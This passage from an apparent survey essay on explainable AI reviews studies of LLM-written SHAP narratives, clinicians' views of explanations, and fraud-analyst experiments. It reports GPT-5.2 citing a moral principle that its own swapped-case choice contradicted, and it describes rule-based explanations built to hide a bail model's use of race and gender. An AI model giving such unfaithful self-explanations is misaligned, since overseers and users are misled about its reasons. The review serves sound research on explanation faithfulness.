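Musicco and colleagues showed people only the finished texts, so the ratings cannot establish whether the texts were better than a plot. To compare systems, they had three language models rank the texts of 14 system variants. The models ranked the new system first for patients and clinicians. For data scientists, they preferred a single prompt that named the audience, probably because its texts included more of the raw numbers. The three models agreed well on the texts for patients and data scientists but poorly on those for clinicians, where the new system had its largest lead. The patient texts required about twelve years of schooling, according to a standard readability formula.

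The experts who read the ore-crushing explanations skipped the breakdown of causes and looked for the recommendation. One of them, who had no background in SHAP, could not follow the section explaining the SHAP values. The experts also preferred "165 bar" to "166.8 bar", and a percentage of maximum speed to raw units. Darm and colleagues therefore dropped the raw values and put a one-sentence summary first. In their example, the program recommends cutting the pressure by 3 bar. According to the text, the operator's acceptance of a coarser product lowers the recommended pressure by about 3.5 bar, and coarser incoming ore raises it by about 0.5 bar. An operator can check that these add up to the 3 bar cut without knowing anything about SHAP.

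An operator setting a machine wants the recommendation first, but P6's business team had to judge a model that would score all their customers. A fluent paragraph about one customer would not have given them the overview they were used to getting from coefficients.

### When the text departs from the numbers

A language model can write a clear and convincing paragraph that does not match the SHAP values. Dwiyanti and colleagues found that ChatGPT sometimes confused f(x), the prediction for the case, with E[f(X)], the average prediction, when both appeared on a common SHAP plot. In the loan example, that would be like telling an applicant with a risk of 27 that her risk was 5. The researchers added a "guard prompt" that defines the symbols and states that a prediction is not a diagnosis.

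A prompt of this kind gives the language model instructions but does not check its output. Dwiyanti and colleagues publish sample output that describes a patient's high level of GGT, a liver enzyme, as "possibly due to alcohol use". The remark is plausible because alcohol can raise GGT, but the liver model had no information about drinking. The remark comes from the language model's general knowledge and does not explain the prediction. A patient who doesn't drink could reasonably object to it.

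Musicco and colleagues use a model to check the text. In one stroke case, the draft written for the patient listed hypertension and gender among the reasons for a positive prediction, although their negative SHAP values meant they had pushed the prediction the other way. The reviewing model detected the error and sent the draft back. The researchers also measured how well the finished texts matched the SHAP record on feature values, the direction of each feature's effect, and the order of the features.

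When another language model extracted the claims, the texts for clinicians and data scientists matched almost perfectly. The patient texts, which left out the feature values on purpose, matched on direction only 70% of the time and on order 79% of the time. A single prompt that named the patient as the reader scored 99% on direction. Some of the 30% of patient-text directions that did not match may come from sentences that give no clear direction, since the score does not separate these from sentences that give the wrong one. Either way, the most elaborate system scored lowest on direction for patients, the readers least able to notice a mistake.

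Musicco and colleagues explain that they reordered the features so that patients would first read about things they could change. Body mass index, for example, moved up and age moved down. This may well be more useful to a patient, but the order then reflects someone's judgement of what the patient should hear, and a reader who takes the first item to be the model's main reason will sometimes be wrong.

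Even a text that passes all three checks can mislead. If a language model tells the loan applicant that her missed payment added 14 points to her risk and her high balance added 8, the values, directions and order are all correct, but she will misread the 14 as she would in the bare SHAP output. Musicco and colleagues rightly instruct their models not to make causal claims, but it is hard to describe an attribution naturally without sounding causal. Rerunning the model without the missed payment would answer her question directly.

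Another interviewee in *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, P16, recommended constant manual checking. That is practical for a few model reviews a month but not for every letter to a customer, so a bank would have to check a sample of the letters. Keeping records also helps. Musicco and colleagues store each draft, review and revision so that an auditor can later find where an error came in. Such records matter more when readers no longer see the SHAP values themselves, as in the ore-crushing system.

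### When the model explains itself

In all these systems, a language model describes how a different model works, and anyone can compare the description with the SHAP values. When a language model makes the decision itself, people usually just ask it for its reasons, so they have no separate scores to compare the answer with. P16 warned that such an explanation may have little to do with the input, however readable it is.

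Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, proposed a way to test these explanations in February 2026. Their idea is that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. For example, a language model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second language model, the predictor, sees the patient, the decision and a similar patient who differs in one or two features. It guesses what the first model will decide about the similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

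$$\text{gain}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the gain is 10 points out of a possible 30, or 33%. A gain of zero means the explanation didn't help, and a negative gain means it misled the predictor.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from five families, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, income, staff turnover, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. Five models acted as predictors. None was state of the art, and several were also among the 18. Explanations helped for every model, with gains of 11% to 37%. They raised the predictors' accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points and, for the best models, corrected about a third of the predictors' mistakes.

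An explanation could help without revealing anything about the model, because it gives a sensible reason for the decision. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. They take this as evidence that a model has some knowledge of itself that an outside model lacks. The advantage is small, however. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes, so another capable model could have supplied close to nine-tenths of the benefit without any access to the original.

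Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. Anyone who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would again choose not to swerve.

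Gains ranged from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on a diabetes dataset. In the task of predicting who earns more than $50,000, misleading explanations were more common when the two people differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in sex, race or age. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly struggled to put the relevant reasoning into words and were not generally hiding social bias. Some models also answer the same question differently each time, which limits how well anyone can predict them, but this explains only part of the shortfall. For the two models the researchers checked, a perfect predictor would have reached gains of 78% and 91%, while the actual gains were about 35%.

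These gains are averages, so a loan officer reading a single explanation cannot tell whether it is misleading. Newer models have since overtaken the ones tested, but it would be risky to assume that stronger models explain themselves better, because Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend with size among the leading commercial models. The predictors were also all language models, and a person might learn less from the same explanation or trust it too much.

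## How clinicians judge whether an explanation is clear

The business team at one bank could not read SHAP plots, which show feature attributions. But in two studies from 2026, most of the doctors and nurses who saw feature attributions said they understood them, and they preferred them to the alternatives. Neither study tested whether the clinicians had read the attributions correctly.

Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed twelve cardiologists, two specialist nurses and an internist in Germany, all of whom help to manage heart failure. Eight of the 15 had never used AI at work. The researchers are developing a system to warn doctors of decompensation, when a failing heart can no longer cope and the patient gets worse. Their prototype estimates the risk from seven blood values, including sodium, haemoglobin and NT-proBNP, a marker of strain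 on the heart. They trained it on at most 173 sets of results and say that it is not ready for real patients.

All 15 clinicians saw the same patient and three explanations of the same prediction. One was a coloured SHAP bar chart. Another was a table of three counterfactuals, each with changed blood values and the risk the model would then predict. The third was a rule from Anchors, a method that looks for a few conditions that are enough to produce the model's answer, whatever the other features are. The rule used two blood values and gave a risk between 67% and 100%.

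Twelve of the clinicians ranked SHAP first, and ten ranked Anchors last. They liked the SHAP chart mainly because they could take it in quickly. "In everyday practice, visualization beats text," one cardiologist said. But SHAP was the only explanation shown as a chart, so some of the preference may have been for pictures over tables and sentences.

Seven of the 15 were confused at some point by the chart's values or labels. "I have to admit, I don't know what a SHAP value is," one cardiologist said. The interviewers cleared up such problems with a short explanation. Fourteen then said that the chart helped them understand the prediction, including at least six of the seven who had been confused. Those six or seven were judging the chart after someone had explained it to them. Haas and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend plain-language legends, short tutorials and reference ranges.

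A nurse said the chart would be complete if it included normal ranges, and a cardiologist wanted to see how each value had changed over time. Normal ranges matter because a doctor compares a blood value with that of a healthy person, whereas SHAP compares the patient with a reference group, which analysts usually take from the training data. More than half of the records in this dataset came from patients who had decompensated. If most of the reference group has high NT-proBNP, a patient's level could be alarming by normal standards and still have only a short bar on the chart. A doctor who didn't know about the reference group might conclude that the value was nothing to worry about.

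Ten clinicians also remarked that the SHAP chart agreed with their own judgement. One had expected NT-proBNP to matter most and was pleased that it did. This agreement makes the chart plausible, but it is weak evidence that the chart is faithful to the model. The researchers had asked two senior cardiologists to check the case and the explanations for clinical plausibility beforehand, so the interviewees were unlikely to see anything strange. Clinicians did not always value agreement. Ten found the Anchors rule too simple, and the internist complained that it only repeated what he or she already knew.

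Six clinicians first read the three rows of the counterfactual table as one patient's progress over time. Others understood the table but worried that a colleague might misuse it. For instance, a doctor who saw that a higher haemoglobin level would lower the predicted risk might order a transfusion, which one cardiologist said would be the wrong step. The model had learned only that haemoglobin and decompensation were correlated in its data.

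### A survey of 39 nurses and physicians

*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) compared the same three types of explanation in a survey of 39 clinicians from two American university health systems, just over half of them nurses. The model, a neural network trained on 284,302 hospital admissions, estimates the risk that a patient on a general ward will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. The attributions were computed with Integrated Gradients instead of SHAP. Like SHAP, Integrated Gradients scores each feature against a reference, here the median of 100 training cases.

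The clinicians reviewed five invented patients, all at high risk. For each one, they looked at a table of measurements and picked the five features they thought best showed the danger. They then saw the three explanations in random order. After each one, they could change their five features, and they rated statements about the explanation from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

| Average response | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
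|---|---|---|---|
| It increased my trust in the prediction | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| It increased my understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| I understood the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Changes to the ranking of features | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Attributions scored highest on every measure. Both attributions and counterfactuals appeared as graphs of the patient's measurements, so a preference for pictures alone is less likely to explain the result. But the ratings differed by only about 0.2 on a scale four points wide. When the clinicians rated each type of explanation in general at the end of the survey, the differences in trust and understanding were no longer statistically significant, and rules were nearly as easy to understand as attributions (0.82 against 0.85).

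The survey gives fewer reasons for these preferences than the interviews do. Of 24 written comments on attributions, 15 were positive, compared with 4 of 23 on counterfactuals and 5 of 25 on rules. Thirty of the 39 clinicians wanted to see only the most important features instead of the full list. Physicians considered explanations more important after using them, while nurses' views did not change on average. Brown and colleagues suggest that physicians can use explanations when reasoning about a diagnosis or treatment, whereas nurses more often follow set protocols.

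Brown and colleagues also take the changed rankings as a sign that explanations can improve clinical decisions, but the ranking task had no right answer, so the study couldn't show whether the new rankings were better. The task also suited attributions, which are themselves rankings of features. An expert clinician had already checked that all five patients seemed to be at high risk, so participants didn't have to spot a wrong prediction.

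The ratings of understanding are also hard to interpret. For one patient, the oxygen setting at a particular hour scored 4.5, meaning it raised the predicted risk by 4.5 standard deviations more than the average for all the other features and times. A clinician could see that 4.5 was the tallest bar and agree that she understood the explanation without knowing what the number meant. Clinicians who already trusted machine learning also reported understanding the explanations better, by about a third of a point for each extra point of trust, so the ratings may partly reflect how they felt about AI in general.

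### When the feature itself means nothing

The cardiologists already knew what sodium and haemoglobin were, but many readers are given explanations that use terms they don't understand. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, give the example of a lender who tells an applicant that her "income" and "character" were too low. She knows what income is and can check the figure, but she cannot tell what "character" means, who assessed it or how to improve it.

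Better charts don't solve this problem. In the toy loan model, a high card balance has a Shapley value of 8. If the bank had named the same feature "behaviour segment 4", its Shapley value would still be 8, but the applicant would learn nothing from it.

Rossberg and colleagues wrote two short questionnaires to measure how well people understand a feature before anyone trains a model on it. One has eight statements for numerical features and the other has nine for categorical features, and people rate each statement from 1 to 5. Most of the statements concern the feature itself, such as whether the reader knows what it measures, understands its units and can tell a high value from a low one. The nurse who asked for normal ranges was missing the last of these. The other three statements are about whether the feature is important for the outcome, whether the model should use it, and whether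 its influence is fair.

The researchers drew their first statements from earlier studies, then revised them with six experts, two small groups of laypeople and a pilot survey of 89 people. They recruited 1,440 adults in English-speaking countries, most of them in the UK. Each person rated three of nine features from lending, hiring and medicine, including debt, personality score and cancer stage. The researchers applied factor analysis, a statistical technique for finding questions that people tend to answer alike, to half of the sample, which produced the two groups of statements. The same grouping fitted the other half's answers much better than a single overall score did. One measure of fit for the numerical version was slightly outside the usual limit, which the researchers attributed to the small number of statements and the type of data.

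The factor analysis shows that the statements in each group belong together, but not that a high score means real understanding. Rossberg and colleagues say that the scale measures perceived understanding. They did not repeat the survey with the same people to check whether answers were stable, and every respondent came from a Western, English-speaking country.

The three statements about the decision also measure approval as much as understanding. In the early discussions, a participant suggested asking whether a feature was fair, with postcodes in mortgage decisions as an example. The researchers decided that fairness was a valid concern but not part of understanding, yet the final scale includes a statement about it. Someone who knows exactly what a postcode is, and objects to its use for that reason, would give it a low score on this part of the scale. The researchers also tried out a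 statement about whether the reader knows how a change in the feature would affect the outcome, which readers of SHAP plots often get wrong, but the final version doesn't include it.

Even so, the first part could be useful to a bank or hospital that wants to find its most obscure features. Among the statements about categories, people agreed least that it was easy to understand how someone had assessed them, averaging 3.3 out of 5. Rossberg and colleagues suggest favouring features with high scores during training, which may reduce accuracy somewhat. A team could instead train the model on all the features and remove the obscure ones from the explanation. This would keep the accuracy, but the researchers point out that the explanation would leave out some of what the model used. For example, an applicant rejected because of her "character" score would be told only about her income.

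### Ratings, questions and tasks

To find out whether an explanation is clear, researchers mainly ask people whether they understood it, ask them questions that have right answers, or give them a task and measure how well they do it. Most studies with clinicians use the first method. In a review of 213 cardiac studies cited by Haas and colleagues, almost half did not evaluate their explanations, and only 11% relied on feedback from healthcare professionals.

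Ratings are easy to collect, and they are the right way to find out whether people would want to use an explanation. But people who misread an explanation usually don't know it, as happened with Shapley values in *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*. A loan applicant who misreads her SHAP values could sincerely rate them as clear, and her rating would count as a success.

A comprehension question would catch the applicant's mistake. A researcher could show her the values 14 and 8, ask for her risk without the missed payment, and compare her answer with the true figure of 9. The result depends heavily on the question, though. If the researcher asked only which feature had the larger score, nearly everyone would answer correctly, and the explanation would look clear. Someone can also pass a test on reading the chart without knowing what to do about the patient or the loan.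 And if the chart misrepresents the model, someone who reads it correctly will still be misinformed, so the researcher has to get the right answers by running the model again.

Task-based tests are closest to what people do at work. But a clinician's performance also depends on her skill, the model's accuracy and the difficulty of the cases, so a good result doesn't prove that she understood the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an example of highlighted punctuation. Tasks can still reveal what ratings miss, though whether explanations improve decisions is a separate question.

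Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, combined ratings with a task in which 23 healthcare professionals decided whether to admit ten fictional cancer patients with COVID-19 to hospital. For the first five patients, they saw only the recommendation and score of a tool called CORONET. For the other five, they also saw where the patient stood among earlier patients and a bar chart of SHAP values. Eighteen of the 23 found the bar chart easy to interpret, but the explanations did not significantly improve participants' understanding of the model, trust in it or satisfaction with it.

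The researchers had designed one patient in each set so that the tool would wrongly recommend sending that patient home. CORONET assesses only the severity of COVID-19, and both patients needed a bed because of complications or risks from recent chemotherapy. Fifteen of the 23 participants followed the wrong advice when it came without an explanation, and 11 did when it came with one. The two cases involved different patients, seen in a fixed order, so the difference may have nothing to do with the explanation. Even with the explanation, 11 people followed the wrong advice, although most people in the study had called the chart easy to read. A SHAP chart covers only the features that a model uses, so it could not show them what CORONET left out.

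Some researchers also count how often people look at explanations. Shia, Peng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling*, a study of 156 nurses at a hospital in Taiwan. The nurses spent six months with hand-made shift schedules and the next six with a computer system that also offered SHAP explanations. All of them had an hour of training. Eighty-two (53%) viewed the explanations at least once per schedule. Those who looked more often were also more satisfied with the system, with a correlation of 0.456, which means that viewing the explanations statistically accounts for about a fifth of the differences in satisfaction.

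Shia and colleagues note that satisfied nurses may have been more willing to look at the explanations, and that the study did not check whether anyone interpreted them correctly. The nurses also had other reasons to be pleased. Their preferences were met more often, and the share of night shifts that went to the least experienced nurses fell from 42% to 27%, about their share of the workforce. No control group received the new schedules without SHAP, so the effect of the explanations cannot be separated from the effect of fairer shifts. In a survey, 122 nurses said the explanations had helped them understand their assignments, 40 more than the number who viewed them regularly. Some may have needed only an occasional look, while others may have been expressing general goodwill towards the system.

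The explanations also covered only part of how shifts were assigned. SHAP was applied to a model that predicts how much work each nurse can take on. A separate optimisation program then assigned the shifts, taking account of staffing levels, legal rest periods and everyone's preferences. A nurse who asked why she had to work on Sunday could learn why the model predicted she had capacity, but not why the program gave her that shift. One manager said that there were fewer complaints because "I can show them the SHAP explanation". Nurses may have complained less because they understood the reasons, or because they found it harder to argue with a chart.

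### Does liking an explanation show that it is right?

Researchers can deliberately make an explanation match its readers' expectations. Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025) did so in *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, a study of eight physicians. Their model distinguishes epileptic seizures from other causes of blackouts, and they used LIME to find the two features that mattered most for each diagnosis. If medical experts had not listed a feature as relevant to the diagnosis, the researchers replaced it with a listed one that mattered less to the model. The resulting explanation would make sense to a neurologist but might not include the model's main reasons. If the physicians liked such an explanation, they would partly be approving of the experts' list.

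Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, used a similar technique to test how far people can be misled. Participants decided whether to trust a model that advises judges on bail by predicting which defendants will flee or commit another crime. The researchers call them domain experts, although all 47 were law students, 16 of whom claimed in-depth knowledge of bail decisions. The students first said which features the model should and should not use. They objected most to race and gender, and most wanted it to consider past time in jail and past failures to appear in court.

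Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the two features the students wanted. To explain it, they wrote three sets of simple rules, each of which matched the model's answer for 97% to 99% of defendants. In the main study, each of 41 students saw either the model itself or one set of rules and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

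| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail and court record | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| Rules A | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Rules B | No | No | 70% |
| Rules C | No | Yes | 88% |

There were only about ten students in each group, but the gap between 9.1% and 88% is too large to put down to chance. The students had also been warned that the rules showed correlations, not causes. It is sensible to reject a bail model that uses race or gender, but the students applied this reasoning to rules that left those features out.

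The rules could match the model so closely because other features carry much of the same information as race and gender. In the toy loan model, suppose that everyone who had missed a payment also had a high card balance, and nobody else did. A rule about card balances would then give the same result for every applicant as a model that used only missed payments. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can agree with a model in every case while using none of the same features. Many researchers report high agreement as evidence that an explanation is faithful, but it does not show that the explanation gives the model's reasons. Only one of six other students trusted the bail model when they could explore different explanations of it, including rules broken down by race or gender.

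Lakkaraju and Bastani misled people by leaving something out of the rules. In July 2026, Correll, Havens and Nourani showed in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* that adding accurate information can have a similar effect. "Trust junk" is material in an explanation that makes a model look trustworthy without helping anyone to judge it. Their model uses only race and gender to predict whether law graduates will pass the bar exam. It predicts that Black men will fail and that everyone else will pass. Its accuracy is 93.7%, which sounds impressive but is lower than the 94.8% achieved by predicting that everyone will pass.

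The researchers recruited 83 people online and divided them into three groups. The first group saw each candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note about the computer scientists who had built the model. The second also saw statistics on the model's accuracy. The third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and short profiles of similar candidates, with their real exam results. Everyone then judged whether eight candidates would pass.

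People who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. A larger share of their mistakes came from following the model (89.3%, against 75.3%). Their average trust score was 25.3, compared with 16.8 for the group with the least information, and they were more satisfied with the explanation. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people noticed a problem with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. Nobody in any group fully worked out how the model made its predictions.

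The groups did not differ significantly in how biased they thought the model was in general or towards women or men, but those who saw more information rated it as fairer with respect to race (4.8 against 3.9 out of 7). The participants were members of the public, and clinicians might be less impressed by charts about their own field. Correll and colleagues deliberately left feature importance scores out of the extra panels because the scores would have revealed the model's reliance on race and gender. SHAP values calculated as in the loan example would have been exactly zero for every other feature.

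## Fraud analysts who decided no better with explanations

A clinician can rate an explanation as clear and still follow bad advice, so ratings don't show whether explanations improve decisions. Fraud review allows a stricter test because retailers eventually learn which purchases were fraudulent. Researchers can show analysts old purchases, time each decision and mark it right or wrong. They did this in two experiments with the same three professional analysts and the same online retailer. In the first, explanations seemed to help a little. In the second, the analysts decided no better with them and took longer.

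The retailer's model is a random forest, which combines many decision trees. It scores each purchase for fraud risk from 0 to 1,000. The system automatically approves the 82.1% of purchases that score below 500 and declines the 3.2% that score above 617. Analysts review the rest, so they mostly see purchases that the model can't clearly classify. They check details such as the billing and delivery addresses, the items, the device and the card's history.

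### The first experiment

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, ran the first experiment at Feedzai, a company that makes fraud-detection software. The analysts approved or declined 1,300 past purchases, half of them fraudulent. They worked first with the purchase data alone, then with the model's score added, and finally with the score and an explanation from one of three tools. The tools were LIME, a version of SHAP for tree models, and TreeInterpreter, which follows a case down each decision tree and credits each feature with the changes in the prediction at the splits that use it. Every explanation listed six features in plain words, with those that pointed to fraud in red and those that pointed away from it in green.

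| What the analysts saw | Purchases | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Good purchases declined | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |

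The analysts were most accurate, at 62%, with no help from the model. With the model's score they were about 15 seconds faster, but their accuracy fell to roughly 50%, the level of chance. Jesus and colleagues suggest that this happened because the purchases were close to the model's decision threshold, where its scores are least certain. Accuracy was 5 to 9 percentage points higher with explanations than with the score alone, but none of the three explanation tools brought it back to 62%.

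### The second experiment

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa, Jesus and colleagues brought the design closer to the analysts' real work in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022; final version 2024). They set the share of fraud at 15%, its actual rate among reviewed purchases. Analysts could also escalate a purchase to a senior colleague, as they can at work. The researchers assumed that the senior colleague would always decide correctly but take ten minutes, and included those ten minutes in the average decision time. Each condition had 500 purchases.

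Two new conditions served as placebos. In one, the explanation listed features picked at random. In the other, it listed irrelevant details, such as the last two digits of the IP address or whether the amount contained a 4.

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Good purchases declined | Time per decision | Revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 79.2 s | 9.5% |
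| Data and score | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 51.3 s | 8.9% |
| With LIME | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 57.7 s | 11.6% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 65.6 s | 10.0% |
| With SHAP | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 67.3 s | 9.7% |
| With random features | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 56.3 s | 9.0% |
| With irrelevant features | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 62.2 s | 9.7% |

This time the score raised accuracy by almost 6 points and saved 28 seconds per decision. About 22 of those seconds came from fewer escalations, which fell from 5.9% to 2.2% of purchases, at ten minutes per escalation.

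Compared with the score alone, none of the explanations made a statistically significant difference to accuracy, fraud caught or revenue. Decisions took 14 seconds longer with TreeInterpreter and 16 seconds longer with SHAP. The analysts did about as well with random features as with real explanations.

The analysts did notice the difference in quality, though. They said they were sure of their decision 24% of the time with the score alone, 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. They were less confident with the two placebos than with the real explanations. But the extra confidence did not lead to better decisions or fewer escalations.

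### Why the benefit disappeared

The first experiment did not clearly show a benefit. Amarasinghe and colleagues write that Jesus and colleagues found a statistically significant gain in accuracy from explanations, but Jesus and colleagues report no significant difference between any explanation and the score alone. The largest gap was 8.7 points, for SHAP. Considered alone, a gap that large would arise by chance roughly 6% of the time. Correcting for the comparison of three tools raises that to about 17%.

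The first change was the share of purchases that were fraudulent. When half are fraudulent, an analyst who approves everything is right 50% of the time. At the real rate of 15%, the same analyst is right 85% of the time, which is better than the analysts did in any condition of the second experiment. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of fraud review at that rate.

Recalculating the first experiment's results for 15% fraud does not remove the benefit of explanations, however. Accuracy would be about 72% with the score alone and 78% to 80% with explanations. With the score alone, the analysts caught 25% of the fraud in the first experiment and 49% in the second, so explanations no longer had a loss to make up there. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the analysts expected fraud to be rare and may have made worse decisions when a sample had too much of it. Chance may also have played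 a part, since the first experiment's score-only condition had just 200 purchases.

The second change was to measure money. A legitimate $100 purchase is worth about $400 to this retailer, because customers tend to come back. Declining it costs about $80 on average, made up of a one-in-two chance of losing the $100 sale and a one-in-ten chance of losing $300 of later business. Approving a fraudulent $100 purchase costs about $300 in refunds, lost goods, fees and further fraud. These weights come from the retailer's data and from the analysts. The share of revenue lost is then

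$$\frac{0.8\,D+3\,F}{4\,L}$$

where *D* is the value of the legitimate purchases that analysts declined, *F* is the value of the fraud they approved, and *L* is the value of all legitimate purchases.

Suppose there are 100 purchases of $100 each, and 15 are fraudulent. The 85 good ones are worth $34,000 to the retailer. An analyst who approves everything is right 85% of the time but loses $4,500 of that, or 13%, which is worse than the result in any of the seven conditions. The score raised accuracy by 6 points but saved only 0.6% of revenue, because analysts who had it declined fewer good purchases, which is the cheaper mistake, but caught hardly any more fraud. Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the calculation with many other weights and found no significant difference between conditions for any of them.

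The third change was in the statistics. Amarasinghe and colleagues had more purchases per condition and used regressions to allow for differences between the three analysts. This mattered most for speed, because the extra data let them detect a slowdown that the first experiment could not confirm. The choice of test hardly mattered for accuracy, which was almost the same with and without explanations. Both teams called a result significant if chance would produce it less than 10% of the time, a looser threshold than the usual 5%.

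A small benefit could have gone unnoticed. With 500 purchases per condition, a gain in accuracy of less than about 4 points would usually not be statistically significant. The analysts also went through the conditions in a fixed order, with SHAP first among the explanations and the placebos last, so they may have become better at ignoring explanations. At least some of them checked the figures in the explanations against the data, which they might not have time to do at work.

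### Real tasks and stand-in tasks

In a real-task evaluation, people use the explanations to do their own jobs on real cases, and the researchers measure success as the employer would. A stand-in evaluation replaces some of this with something easier to arrange, such as online volunteers or a simpler task. The first fraud experiment used real analysts, real purchases and a model in daily use, but its mix of cases and its measure of success differed from those of the job.

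In one common stand-in task, people predict the model's output. Someone who can do this understands the model to some extent, but a fraud analyst already has the model's score and has to decide whether the purchase is fraudulent. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, where people's accuracy at predicting the model's output with explanations did not show whether the explanations would help them make the actual decision.

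Results from volunteers may also not carry over to analysts because analysts have more expertise. A volunteer may learn from an explanation that a mismatch between two addresses is suspicious, but an analyst has known this for years. Amarasinghe and colleagues think their model may have been picking up the same signals as the analysts. Studies with volunteers can be larger, though, since a company may employ only three analysts, while researchers can recruit hundreds of people online in a few days.

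In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) showed each of 796 participants ten pairs of models that predict the price of an Airbnb listing. For each pair, participants chose the model they thought would be more accurate on new listings. One model was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. The new listings were in New York, so the New York model was the right answer. Participants saw each model's prediction and error for one listing, along with a bar chart of feature scores. The scores came from SHAP, from a simple regression (ridge or lasso), or from a random generator.

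| Source of the scores | Correct with 19 numerical features | Correct with 8 more features |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

With 19 features, real scores helped by 3 to 6 points. With the extra features, which included categories such as the type of room, SHAP did much better than random scores, but both regressions did worse than random. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people with random scores chose the model with the smaller error on the listing they were shown, a rule that would have been right six times out of ten. If so, the regression scores led people away from that rule.

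SHAP may have done well partly because the choice was easier. With the extra features, the two models behind the SHAP charts scored 0.65 and 0.29 on the researchers' accuracy measure, a wider gap than between the ridge models, which scored 0.61 and 0.46. The participants were novices and the task was artificial, so none of these percentages can be used to predict how well an analyst would do.

### Accepting advice that is wrong

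In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) examined overreliance, or accepting a model's output when it is wrong. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the American law school entrance test. They chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person, so that the two together had room to do better than either alone. Some participants saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence as a percentage. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted text for the reviews or a short written argument for the logic questions.

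People were more accurate with the AI than without it, but explanations did not significantly improve their accuracy further. On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw the words that led to its answer were right 88% of the time. The AI was wrong on 8 of the 50 reviews. If an explanation persuades someone to accept one more correct answer and one more wrong one, the number they get right does not change.

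On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer improved people's accuracy when the AI was right and reduced it when the AI was wrong. On the book reviews, people who saw explanations did about 5% better than the confidence-only group when the AI was wrong. Most of its mistakes there were easy to spot, and many participants said they had learned to ignore the AI.

Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining the two most likely answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with its doubtful answers less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. It also did not improve significantly when one of the researchers chose the highlights by hand. The AI models in this 2020 study were much weaker than today's, so its accuracy figures are dated. A more accurate AI would give people fewer wrong answers to accept, but those errors might be harder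 to spot.

### More favourable results

In some studies, people decided better with an explained model than without one. Bansal and colleagues list eight, on tasks that include spotting fake hotel reviews and predicting loan defaults. In all eight, the AI alone outperformed people who had its help. A person in such a study can therefore improve by agreeing with the AI more often, whether or not the explanation makes sense.

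Bansal and colleagues and Amarasinghe and colleagues both discuss a 2018 study in which five anaesthetists used recorded surgical data to predict when a patient's oxygen would fall too low. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the doctors scored 0.66 by themselves and 0.78 with a model and SHAP explanations, while the model alone scored 0.81. The doctors never used the model's predictions without the explanations, so the study cannot show whether SHAP helped.

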